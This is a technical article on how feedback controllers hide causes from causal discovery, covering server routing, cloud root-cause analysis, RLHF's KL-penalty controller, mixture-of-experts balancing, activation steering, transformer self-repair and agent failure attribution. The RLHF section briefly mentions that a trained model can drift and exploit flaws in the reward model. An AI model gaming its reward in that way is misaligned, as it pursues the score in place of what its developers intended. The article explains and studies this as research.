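A second theorem gives a guarantee for this method. With K servers, a slow server at relative speed α and N independent rows, the chance of naming the right server is at least

1 − (K − 1) × exp(−(1 − α)²N / 8K²)

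once the load is high enough. For ten servers and one at half speed, a 95% guarantee requires about 16,600 rows. Simulations suggest that the method usually needs far fewer.

In one illustration with 30 servers at 95% load, server 15 slows down in the fourth of nine time windows. Its count of potential actions drops visibly from that window on, but a chart of average queue lengths barely changes. Xu and Mendelson give no error rates for this run, but they measure reliability in separate simulations. For a slowdown of known size, average queue lengths in most cases needed a much longer window to identify the slow server as often as potential actions did.

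They also tested a continuous monitoring rule on 20 servers. It raises an alarm if one server gets less than 65% as many jobs as each of the others. False alarms were rare with windows of at least 400 to 500 rounds, where at most one job arrives per round. The table shows how long the rule took on average to identify a server that had dropped to 40% of its normal speed, using windows of 400 rounds.

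| Load | Rounds needed with potential actions | Rounds needed with actual routing decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 832 | 916 |
| 80% | 712 | 672 |
| 95% | 680 | 632 |

Actual routing decisions worked better at high load but worse at 50% load, possibly because of ties for the shortest queue. With ten equally fast servers at half load, two or more tie at least 44% of the time, and the dispatcher's choice between them contains no information about their speed.

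Which variables the log records also matters, because this dispatcher equalizes queue lengths, not waiting times. If two queues are equally long but one server works at half speed, a job there takes about twice as long, so a log of each server's response times would show the slowdown. If the dispatcher balanced expected waiting times instead, the waiting times would be similar and the slow server would have a shorter queue.

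### Root-cause analysis of cloud services

When a cloud service fails, engineers try to find the component where the problem started. Some tools learn a causal graph and search it for that component. According to *Root Cause Analysis of Failures from Partial Causal Structures*, MicroCause runs the PC algorithm on service metrics to learn its graph. The paper's own method learns a graph from normal operation and, after a failure, tests which metrics' distributions have changed. It assumes a graph without cycles, no hidden common causes and an extended form of faithfulness.

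If there is a single root cause and a metric's distribution hasn't changed, these assumptions let the method rule out all the metric's ancestors in the graph without checking them. On a controlled server, this can rule out the actual root cause. Suppose failing hardware slows down every reply and the capacity controller adds machines to compensate. Once latency is back on target, its distribution looks the same as before the failure, so the method rules out everything that affects latency, including the hardware.

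*Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (Schkoda and Janzing, 2025) presents a method that allows feedback and doesn't require a known causal graph. It assumes that each variable is a linear function of the others plus noise, and that a fault adds a large amount to one or a few variables. The method uses rows from normal operation to fit a model that predicts each variable from all the others, then measures each prediction's error on a single abnormal row.

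Provably, only the root causes and their parents can have unusually large prediction errors, apart from the effects of ordinary noise. The method then drops every variable whose own value looks normal, which leaves the root causes and any of their parents that are in a feedback loop with them. If the graph has no cycles and there is one root cause, the method identifies it uniquely. The proof assumes that the effects of several linked root causes never cancel exactly.

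A server with a proportional controller shows how this works:

P = O + D + noise

O = −kP + noise

If an unlogged hardware fault raises latency, the prediction errors are large for latency (P) and its two parents, the controller's correction (O) and the load (D). The load is normal, so the method drops it and returns latency and the correction. This short list is correct, but an engineer still has to find out which of the two the fault affected first.

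An integral controller violates one of the assumptions, because its correction depends on earlier errors as well as on the values in the same row. On the server that corrects its whole error at each step, only latency is abnormal in the first row after the fault, and the method correctly identifies it as the cause. One step later, latency is back to normal and only the correction is abnormal, so the method wrongly identifies the controller as the cause.

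Schkoda and Janzing's method of preparing real data would cause a further problem on that server. They merge strongly correlated columns and keep the components that explain at least 90% of the variance. Load and correction have a correlation of −0.99 there, so a single component explains 99.5% of their variance. This step would therefore discard the other component, which is proportional to their sum, O + D, the deviation in latency.

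On PetShop, a set of records from a cloud application with 41 services and deliberately injected performance problems, the method did clearly better than chance but about as well as simply ranking services by how abnormal their own metrics were. All the methods tested often did poorly at the start of an incident and improved in the middle, when the faulty services themselves were highly abnormal. The PetShop results therefore give little evidence about how well the methods find faults that a controller has hidden.

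### The penalty on drift in reinforcement learning

Controllers also adjust AI models during training. No published study seems to have run causal discovery on the logs of the training and steering controllers described below, so their effects on discovery are inferred from their update rules.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model to write replies that get high scores from a reward model, which predicts human preferences. The trained model can drift far from the original and exploit flaws in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a coefficient β times the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's output probabilities have changed. In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a controller that adjusts β to keep the KL divergence near a target:

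e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1e)

P is the KL divergence, R is its target and O is the penalty, which β sets. D is everything else that affects how far the model drifts, such as how strongly the reward model distinguishes good replies from bad ones. Ziegler and colleagues call this a proportional controller in log space. But each update adds about 0.1e to log β, so β accumulates past errors, like the output of an integral controller.

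Suppose the rewards of the original model's replies follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. At the best trade-off between reward and penalty, the log would record a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²) and an average reward σ²/β above the original model's.

| Situation | σ | β | KL divergence | Gain in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.25 | 8 | 4 |
| Rewards spread out, β fixed | 2 | 0.25 | 32 | 16 |
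| Rewards spread out, β adjusted | 2 | 0.5 | 8 | 8 |

If β stays fixed, doubling the spread of the rewards quadruples the KL divergence. With the controller, β doubles and the KL divergence returns to 8. Because β can rise by at most 2% per update, this takes about 35 updates, so a log with one row every few hundred updates would probably miss the adjustment. In such a log, the KL divergence looks flat, and the change in the reward spread shows up in β.

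An engineer could also misread the penalty's effect from the same log. β and the reward both double between the first and last rows of the table, so a stronger penalty appears to increase the reward. But at a fixed spread, doubling β would halve the gain.

The formula also shows what PC would do. A 1% increase in β lowers the KL divergence by about 2%, so each update removes about a fifth of a small error. In logarithms, this loop has the same equations as the controlled server. If the logarithm of σ has a correlation of 0.99 between updates, and the model adapts fully to each new β, the correlations between the logarithms are:

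| Pair | Correlation in the log | Direct arrow in the true graph |
|---|---|---|
| KL and σ | 0.21 | yes, from σ to KL |
| KL and β | −0.02 | yes, in both directions |
| σ and β | 0.97 | no |

From 200 independent rows, PC would usually return KL → σ ← β. According to this graph, the model's drift and the penalty both change the reward model's scores, which is backwards. A real model adapts more slowly than this calculation assumes, so the exact numbers will differ.

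### Balancing the load across experts

A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to only a few of them. If some experts get too many tokens, they slow down training, while the neglected ones learn too little. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, prevent this by giving every expert a bias b. The router gives each expert a score s for each token and picks the experts with the highest s + b. After each batch of training data, the bias changes by a small fixed step:

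new b = b + 0.001 × sign(average load − this expert's load)

P is the number of tokens an expert receives, R is the average over all experts, and O is the bias. D is the router's own preference for the expert, which depends on the text and the router's weights. *ID Balancing* (Jin, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule as integral control with a fixed step, because the bias adds up the signs of past errors.

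The rule makes the load very even. In a model with one billion parameters, the busiest expert received on average 4% more tokens than its equal share. With the usual alternative, which adds a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, it received 72% more. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the load of each of *E* experts comes within *E* − 1 tokens of the average and stays there. With 64 experts and an average load of 10,000 tokens, that is 63 tokens, or 0.6% of the average.

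Suppose the loads are balanced and the router then starts scoring one expert 0.05 higher for every token. That expert's load jumps, and the others fall below average. Its bias then drops by 0.001 per batch while theirs rise by 0.001, so after about 25 batches the bias changes offset the higher score and the router chooses the same experts as before. A log with one row per thousand batches would probably show no change in load.

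The biases do record the change, but their raw values understate it. The favored expert's bias has fallen by only 0.025, and all the others have risen by the same amount. Jin and colleagues point out that the fixed-step rule lets the average bias drift, although adding the same number to every bias does not affect routing. An analyst should therefore subtract each row's average bias from the biases in that row, which gives a drop of almost 0.05 if there are many experts.

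The higher score can also keep affecting the model after the load has returned to normal, because Wang and colleagues use the bias only to choose experts, while the weight of an expert's output still depends on s. An engineer who judged an expert's influence by its token count would miss this effect.

Control is less precise when the router chooses from many more experts. Jin and colleagues trained models that send each token to 3 of 768 experts. With the fixed-step rule, a layer's busiest expert at one point received more than 200 times the average load. Over the last thousand steps, the busiest expert in a layer still received about 73% more tokens than average. These uneven loads may still contain evidence of the router's preferences.

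Their own controller removes more of this evidence. It makes larger corrections for larger errors and adds an extra correction when an imbalance is getting worse:

new b = b + Kᵢe + K_d × (change in e, if the imbalance is growing)

Here e is the expert's shortfall as a fraction of the average load, and Kᵢ and K_d are the gains. After each update, the method also subtracts the average bias, which makes the biases easier to compare over time. In the model with 3 active experts out of 768, the method reduced the worst overload by more than half compared with the best existing method.

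Another method, used for Kimi K3, calculates each bias directly from the router's scores in the latest batch. Jin and colleagues classify it as a generalized form of proportional control. It also resembles feedforward control, because the scores are the disturbance that the bias has to offset. Under either description, the bias mirrors the scores and the load stays nearly level.

The older penalty method balances the load by changing the router's weights. Training also changes these weights to match tokens to suitable experts, so no column in the log contains the load correction by itself.

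The bias rule runs only during training. If the operator keeps the final biases fixed in deployment, nothing offsets a change in the text, and each expert's load varies with the kind of requests the model receives. An analyst could therefore find a link between text and load in deployment logs that was missing from the same model's training logs.

### Steering a model's activations

Activation steering changes a model's behavior while it runs by adding a vector to its activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, calculate these vectors with a PID controller, which combines proportional, integral and derivative terms. The controller moves through the model's layers instead of through time. At layer k, the error r(k) is the difference between the average activation on prompts with the desired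 behavior and the average on prompts without it. The steering vector is

u(k) = K_p r(k) + Kᵢ [r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + K_d [r(k) − r(k−1)]

P is the average activation on the prompts without the desired behavior, R is the average on the prompts with it, and O is the steering vector. D comes from differences between prompts, which affect how the average error changes from layer to layer.

The method reduced the share of toxic replies by Gemma2-2B, a small language model, from 4.17% to 0.51%. The best earlier method in the comparison reduced it to 0.68%.

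Nguyen and colleagues call the design closed-loop, but it has no feedback while the model processes a prompt. They calculate r(k) in advance from averages over a training set, so each layer has one fixed vector, which the model uses for every prompt. In one variant, a loop exists while they construct the vectors, because they apply the steering at earlier layers before measuring the error at the next one. In the other, they measure all the errors without steering, so there is no loop even during construction.

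The two stages therefore produce different logs. While the researchers construct the steering vectors with feedback, the integral term pushes the average error toward a flat zero in later layers, and the vectors contain the information about the disturbance. In a log of the finished system, the vectors are constant while the activations still vary from prompt to prompt. A constant column has no correlation with anything, so PC could not connect the steering to the model's behavior, but this failure comes from the lack of variation rather than from feedback.

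Other steering methods do respond to the current input. *RAPTOR* (2026) uses a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether a concept is present. RAPTOR chooses the steering strength for each layer so that the probe's estimated probability reaches about 0.9999. For a logistic probe, this corresponds to a score of 9.21. If each unit of strength raises the score by 1, a prompt with an unsteered score of −3 needs a strength of 12.21, and one with a score of 4 needs 5.21.

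Both prompts end up with the same score, so a log of prompts and final scores would make it look as if the prompt has no effect on the score. The missing information is in the steering strength, which equals 9.21 minus the unsteered score. The method is closer to feedforward than feedback control, because it can calculate the required strength from the unsteered activations. *RAPTOR* skips cases that are already in the target range, and it steered about 54% to 83% of cases, depending on the task.

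*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a feedback loop that operates while the model runs. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. At every time step, the method measures a quantity such as height, compares it with a target and adjusts how strongly it steers selected neurons. Earlier work kept the steering strength constant, which often made the robot worse at its task because the steering did not adapt to changes in the environment.

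Here P is the measured height and O is the set of steering strengths. R is the target height, which the researchers set to twice the initial height. D is everything else that affects the height, including the scene and the instruction. If the controller works well, the height settles near its target in every scene, and the steering strengths show how much correction each scene required.

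## Compensation inside a neural network

Researchers know a neural network's causal graph, because they know which parts feed into which, and they can record every number inside it. They still have to find out which parts matter for a given answer. They usually do this by ablation, which means removing a component's output, or replacing it with an irrelevant one, and measuring how the answer changes. In language models the answer often changes less than expected, because later parts of the network make up for some of the loss.

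### Direct and total effects of a component

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, processes text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, a block of neurons that processes each token separately. Every component adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, and later components take that sum as their input. After the last layer, the network rescales the sum and converts it into a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

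A component's direct effect on a logit is its term in this sum. Ablating the component measures its total effect, because later components then run on the altered sum.

Suppose an attention head adds 2.0 to the logit of the correct next token. When researchers remove the head, the outputs of later layers change and restore 1.5. The logit falls by only 0.5, so an ablation study would report a quarter of the head's direct effect.

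The replacement can be zero, the component's average output, or its output on an unrelated text. Researchers call the last of these resample ablation.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this compensation in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model. They gave it 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. For every prompt, they ablated each layer's attention heads or MLP in turn by replacing the original outputs with outputs from 15 other prompts. They then compared the direct effects of all later layers before and after each ablation.

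In experiments on the Hydra effect, removing one attention layer, such as layer 18, made a later one, layer 20, contribute much more to the answer, while other attention layers hardly changed. The effect is named after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

In the intact network, late MLP layers often lowered the logit of the most likely token, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. They compensated by lowering it less once the attention layer that promoted that token was ablated. This reduction in erasure accounted for more of the compensation at greater depth, and for almost all of it after an ablation at layer 23 of 32.

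Either mechanism could produce the numbers in the example:

| | Head | Later layers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, intact network | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Erasure, head removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup, intact network | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Backup, head removed | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The sum falls by 0.5 in both cases. The two mechanisms together restored about 70% of the lost logit for ablations in the middle layers, where compensation was strongest.

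The study also found that the Chinchilla model compensated even though its developers had not used dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. This ruled out an early explanation from researchers who had noticed backup heads in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and suspected that dropout caused them.

### Self-repair of single heads

A year later, Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect on ordinary text, in several families of models, and with single heads instead of whole layers. They measured it as

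self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

In the example this is −0.5 − (−2.0) = 1.5.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, later components restored more than the head had contributed, so removing the head improved the prediction. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of the effect poorly predicted how far the logit would fall when the head was removed.

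Rushing and Nanda found two mechanisms of compensation. One is LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so LayerNorm divides the remaining contributions by a smaller number. If those contributions add up to a logit of 15, a 2% smaller divisor raises that logit by about 0.3. By a rough estimate, this rescaling restored around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers.

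The other mechanism is erasure by a small number of neurons. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible differed between prompts. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single clear explanation.

### Opposition that is already there

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) suggests that much of this compensation is present before anyone removes anything. The researchers asked four language models whether simple statements were true and found, in each model, one or two neurons that carried about half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, they moved their activations in steps between the value for a true statement and the value for a matching false one, in either direction.

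The responses were close to straight lines, as expected if a component always opposes the signal in proportion to its strength. A backup that switches on when the signal fails would instead stay flat at first and then rise. Lines fitted at three settings also predicted two settings in between, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation depending on the model. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those opposed the signal. On this account, the compensation seen after ablation comes from removing opposition that was already present.

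Ahmad and colleagues present this as the single explanation that Rushing and Nanda doubted. That claim is too broad, because they tested only one true-or-false task and a set of components chosen because their outputs related to words for truth and falsity. But the straight lines are good evidence against a switch in those components. LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the response there, though Rushing and Nanda's 30% is a share of a different quantity.

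Layers also oppose each other in ordinary use. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous one wrote. Scaling up the earlier layer's output increased the reversal roughly in proportion. The pattern was absent early in training and developed as training went on. It can't fully explain self-repair, because GPT-2 compensates for lost heads without showing it.

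Compensation also appears to weaken as models grow. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) had models complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to". They measured the logit of the right name (Mary) minus that of the wrong one (John), then removed attention heads that together contributed 0.5 to this difference. The rest of the network restored about 0.55 in a model with 410 million parameters, slightly more than the loss, but only about 0.12 in one with 12 billion.

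Part of the reason is that the small model has more suppression that can be removed. Its copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of a name the model is about to predict, normally subtract about 1.1 from the margin, compared with 0.2 in the large model.

### Why this is not a feedback loop

Self-repair could be mistaken for a weak controller if judged only by its result. A proportional controller with a gain of 3 leaves a quarter of any disturbance uncorrected, so it would also reduce a loss of 2.0 to 0.5.

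The causal structure is different in a forward pass, the computation that turns a text into scores for the next token. Information flows only from earlier layers to later ones, so the final logit affects none of them. The head in the example affects the logit directly, with an effect of 2.0, and through later layers, with an effect of −1.5. These paths form the same triangle as in the example of the router that sends long prompts to faster machines, but here they cancel only in part.

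The controlled server's graph also has no cycle once we unfold it over time, so the lack of a cycle in the network does not by itself settle whether the network has feedback. The server has feedback because the same controller measures latency again at the next step, including the effect of its last correction. That measurement would also include anything else that had pushed latency up, but nothing in the network would restore a logit that was lowered by 2.0 after the last layer.

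One could still treat successive layers as successive steps of a controller. Rushing and Nanda discuss a hypothesis like this, called iterative inference, in which the current sum is a guess and each layer reduces the guess's error. They found some support for it. When they gave GPT-2's backup heads the input that the main heads normally receive, the backup heads began to perform the main heads' function.

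Compensation inside a neural network is better described as partial path cancellation than as feedback control. A controller would keep correcting whatever error remained, but in the Hydra study the attention response was concentrated in one later layer, and Patrawala and colleagues found that layers further apart mostly don't oppose each other. Each layer also has its own weights and runs once per forward pass. However, a network in which many layers repeatedly corrected the same quantity would come close to an unrolled feedback loop.

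Training contains a feedback loop that measures the model's errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. The usual argument that cancellation would be a coincidence assumes coefficients drawn at random, so it is weak for the opposing effects inside a trained network. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that the self-repair of one GPT-2 head grew as researchers trained the model further on the two-names task. Once training ends, however, the weights stay fixed.

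### A loop through generated text

Feedback becomes possible when a model generates more than one token, because each token is part of the input for the next forward pass and so affects the model's later computation.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues observed such a loop in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026). They steered models toward an irrelevant subject throughout each reply. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began answering a question about probability by describing body positions, then wrote that it had made a mistake and returned to probability, even though the steering continued. The controlled variable is how well the reply fits the question, the disturbance is the steering, and the controller's output is the correction.

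This self-correction is a weak controller. The large model restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of steered replies, and four smaller models did so in less than 1%. Instructing the large model to stop when it noticed itself going off topic raised its rate to 14.8%. A log of these replies would still clearly show the effect of steering.

The text itself seems to trigger most corrections. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the model an off-topic opening without steering it, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases. After a correction, the model stayed on topic better than the recent text alone could explain, so some of the resistance may come from inside the network.

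### Components that ablation misses

Intervening usually reveals causes that a log hides, but an ablation can miss a component because the rest of the network can still change in response. On the two-names task, GPT-2 small has three main heads that copy the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three lowers the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68.

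*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of measuring the effect of one of the three main heads. Inserting the head's normal output into a run on a prompt with unrelated names raised the margin by 2.575, the largest effect of any head in the model. Replacing its output in a normal run lowered the margin by only 0.294, which ranks it twelfth. The results differ because the head's effect depends on what the other components are doing.

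Backups are easy to miss because removing one while the main heads still work may change nothing, so it appears to have no role. Gong and colleagues therefore remove the main heads first and look for components whose ablation then matters more than before. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

Four of the eight known backup heads behave much like the main heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of those four have about the same effect whether or not the main heads are present, so they contribute in their own right and the list of backups needs revision.

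Researchers can measure a direct effect that compensation hides by freezing the later components. They run the intact network, save these components' outputs, and hold them at those values while removing the head. In the example, the later layers can then no longer restore 1.5 to the logit, so it falls by the full 2.0. This method works for both erasure and backup, but the result is exact only if researchers also freeze the divisor in the final LayerNorm.

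Gupta and colleagues froze only the copy-suppression heads and the backup heads that responded most. The table shows how far the margin fell in six Pythia models, where a negative number means it rose.

| Parameters | Direct contribution removed | Fall with later heads free | Fall with selected heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
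| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the two smallest models, the removed heads would look useless or harmful under ordinary ablation, but freezing recovers nearly all of their contribution. At 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, the effect measured with freezing matches the direct effect poorly. Freezing some heads also changes the input to later unfrozen components, so the effect measured with a partial freeze can be smaller or larger than the direct effect.

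The direct effect can also misstate a component's importance. Early layers in the Chinchilla model had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they work by supplying later layers with information. Holding everything after them fixed would make them look irrelevant.

### Could the repair be an artefact?

Ablation can put a network into a state that no real text would produce. Rushing and Nanda warn that some self-repair may be an uninteresting consequence of this. The LayerNorm effect is a by-product of arithmetic, although they had first assumed that self-repair was purposeful.

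Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several common interventions push activations outside their natural range. This is harmless if the difference does not affect later layers. But if the unusual activations switch on a pathway that the network never uses otherwise, the experiment is misleading because it produces the expected answer through the wrong mechanism.

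To find out how often this happens, Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models, built a test to detect them, and then applied the test to unmodified models. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons being outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did for one kind of intervention on a grammar task. This is only indirect evidence about self-repair, because the interventions were meant to change an answer, not to remove a component. The test was also unreliable for pathways whose neurons each stay within their natural range.

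The opposition between components is unlikely to be entirely an artefact of intervention. Ahmad and colleagues found it while keeping the altered neurons between two naturally occurring values, and Patrawala and colleagues found it without intervening at all. The measured amount of repair is less certain, because it depends on what replaces the missing output. Rushing and Nanda found that replacing the output of one head in a small Pythia model with zeros could raise the correct logit, although the head had been contributing to it. No attention or MLP layers follow that head, so only the final rescaling could have caused the increase.

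## Explaining agent failures from execution logs

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. It calls a tool, such as a search engine or a database, reads the result and decides what to do next. Many agents also check their work and try again when something goes wrong, which creates a feedback loop. When a run fails anyway, developers usually search its log for the step that caused the failure.

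### Retries as feedback

*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of collaborative multi-agent systems, describes the log of a run as a time-ordered sequence of contexts, messages, tool calls, decisions and responses from the environment. Most of this is text, so an analyst has to turn the log into a table before running a discovery algorithm, with a row for each step or run and columns such as tool errors, number of steps and success.

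The survey defines "failure attribution" as finding the agent and step responsible for a failure. Its formal definition identifies them only in failed runs, so it excludes errors that an agent recovers from. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *DCFA* that agents can often recover from malformed outputs and incomplete searches by checking their work or calling a tool again.

*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which a verifier, such as a set of software tests, checks each attempt. If the attempt fails, the agent revises it, generates a new one or returns to an earlier step. *CyberCorrect* (2026) models self-correction as a control loop, with an error detector as the sensor and an error-free answer as the set point.

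In the notation used for the server, P is the number of errors the verifier finds in the current answer, and R is zero. O is the correction, and D is everything that introduces errors, including faulty tools. If the loop works well, P ends at zero in nearly every run, and the number of attempts varies with D.

The loop controls the verifier's verdict, which can differ from real success, so errors the verifier can't detect still reach the final answer. Control also ends when the agent reaches its limit on attempts, just as it does when a server runs out of spare machines. It is unclear whether ordinary verification follows any simple control law. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) warns that ordinary verification may work differently from the loop it studied, which had a known control law and used outside code to compute each correction.

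### A faulty tool that rarely causes failure

Suppose an agent answers customers' questions by looking up their orders. In 20% of runs the lookup tool is faulty, which gives each answer a 50% chance of being wrong instead of the usual 10%. A verifier compares every answer with the order record and makes the agent try again if they don't match, up to ten attempts. The agent also misunderstands 5% of questions, whether or not the tool is faulty, and the verifier can't detect this.

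| | Working tool | Faulty tool |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a lookup goes wrong | 10% | 50% |
| Average number of attempts | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Runs that fail | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| Runs that would fail without retries | 14.5% | 52.5% |

The faulty tool causes a failure only if all ten attempts go wrong, which happens about once in a thousand runs. Across the whole log, tool faults have a correlation of 0.45 with the number of attempts and 0.002 with failure. A few dozen runs are enough to detect the first correlation, but detecting the second would take about 2.7 million. From a log of 1,000 runs, the PC algorithm would usually connect tool faults to the number of attempts and would leave failure unconnected to both.

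While the verifier works, repairing the tool would prevent few failures. But if the verifier broke down and accepted every answer, the failure rate with a faulty tool would rise tenfold.

Reading only the failed runs doesn't help. The tool was faulty in 20.3% of them, almost the same share as in all runs. In 98% of the failed runs with a faulty tool, the agent had misunderstood the question and would have failed with a working tool too. A reader might well blame the tool, though, because the logs of these runs often contain lookup errors and repeated attempts.

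In real logs, too, extra steps are an unreliable sign of failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) analyzes simulated customer-service runs. A randomly chosen failed run has a longer transcript than a randomly chosen successful one 74% of the time in airline tasks, but only 46% in retail tasks.

### Causal discovery on agent logs

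The survey compares 29 failure attribution methods and lists only one as causal discovery. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) present that method in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*.

Their system looks for the agent responsible for a failure, then for the responsible step. It works out from the log which steps used the output of earlier ones, draws arrows in the direction the data flowed, and reverses them to get what they call a performance causal graph. This reversal is hard to justify on their own example, in which one agent collects incomplete data and causes the agent that analyzes it to fail, so the cause runs in the same direction as the data. The reversed arrows may simply help the method search backward from a failure, since its accuracy in finding the responsible step fell by 8.1 percentage points without them.

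To find the critical step, the system uses a discovery algorithm called CDC-MAS, which has four stages:

1. It describes each step by its technical difficulty, its interactions between agents, its timing and the consistency of its content. A neural network also condenses the task, the agents' settings and the course of the run into a context vector, a list of numbers meant to capture influences on the whole run.
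2. It runs conditional independence tests, always conditioning on the context vector, to build a skeleton of possible effects over time.
3. It directs the remaining edges, using the context vector as a stand-in for hidden common causes.
4. It multiplies the strengths of the arrows along each path from a step to the outcome, adds up the paths and ranks the steps by the result.

The final ranking also depends on how much a simulated correction of each step would improve the outcome.

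Ma and colleagues state that CDC-MAS recovers the true graph from enough data under the Markov condition, faithfulness and "contextual sufficiency", which presumably means the context vector accounts for hidden common causes. They acknowledge that reversing the arrows requires a graph without cycles and is limited in systems with complex feedback loops.

They don't report separate results for agents that retry, but the algorithm would probably miss the effect of tool faults on these agents' outcomes. It takes only failed runs, so it never receives a run in which the retries succeeded. For the order-lookup agent, this excludes 95% of the runs with a faulty tool. If the outcome column records only success or failure, it has the same value in every remaining row, and no independence test can connect it to another variable. Adding the successful runs would make the outcome vary, but its correlation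 with tool faults would be so close to zero that the algorithm would probably delete the real connection.

Keeping only failed runs also conditions on a collider. Without retries, the lookup tool would be faulty in 20% of the failed runs where the agent misunderstood the question and in 56% of the other failed runs, although faults and misunderstandings are independent. An algorithm could wrongly infer a causal connection from this difference.

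Ma and colleagues tested the method on Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs in which people marked the agent and step responsible for the failure. They compared it with random guessing and three ways of having OpenAI's GPT-4o read the log.

| | Best baseline | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step, automatically generated systems | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| Correct step, hand-built systems with longer runs | 7.0% | 18.2% |
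| Correct agent, automatically generated systems | 54.3% | 48.5% |
| Correct agent, hand-built systems | 55.2% | 56.8% |

The test set was only a tenth of the benchmark, or about 18 runs. If the figures come from those runs, they are very imprecise. A separate experiment provides better evidence because it includes an intervention. GPT-4o used the diagnoses to repair 50 failed runs, and the researchers reran them from the repaired step. The reruns succeeded 37.8% of the time, compared with 18.3% after random changes.

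### Doubtful labels and graphs drawn by language models

Human labels are a weak standard for agents that retry. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different team, reviewed 29 of the Who&When runs for *DoVer* and found the labels uncertain in 14. In nine of those 14, the agent made several plans in one run, and each attempt could have its own decisive mistake. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones.

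A method can also score well without reading the log. In the data that Naagarajan and Streif tested, a rule that always picks the last step as the cause was right 67% to 96% of the time. They replayed 596 failed customer-service runs and found in only 66 of them a step that made success impossible. In the others, the agent stopped while it could still have reached the goal, and by convention the label marks the point where it stopped.

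Other log-based methods build their graphs from a language model's judgments instead of statistical tests. In DCFA, the model draws an arrow from one step to a later one if it judges that the later step would not have happened without the earlier one and would plausibly have happened with it. *SIRCA* (2026) starts from a user's complaint and has a language model judge whether a proposed repair would have worked, without rerunning the agent. These methods don't rely on faithfulness, but the model's judgments about what would have happened can also be wrong.

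*AgentTrace* (2026) traces a causal graph backward from the visible error, and it ranked the true cause first in 94.9% of 550 test scenarios. A language model given the same kind of log made 173 mistakes, and in almost half of them it picked the step where the error became visible instead of the step that caused it.

### Changing a step and rerunning

A more direct test of whether a step caused a failure is to change the step and rerun everything after it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) keeps everything before a chosen step unchanged, has the same model make that decision again, and continues the run many times. If far fewer of these runs fail, the original decision contributed to the failure.

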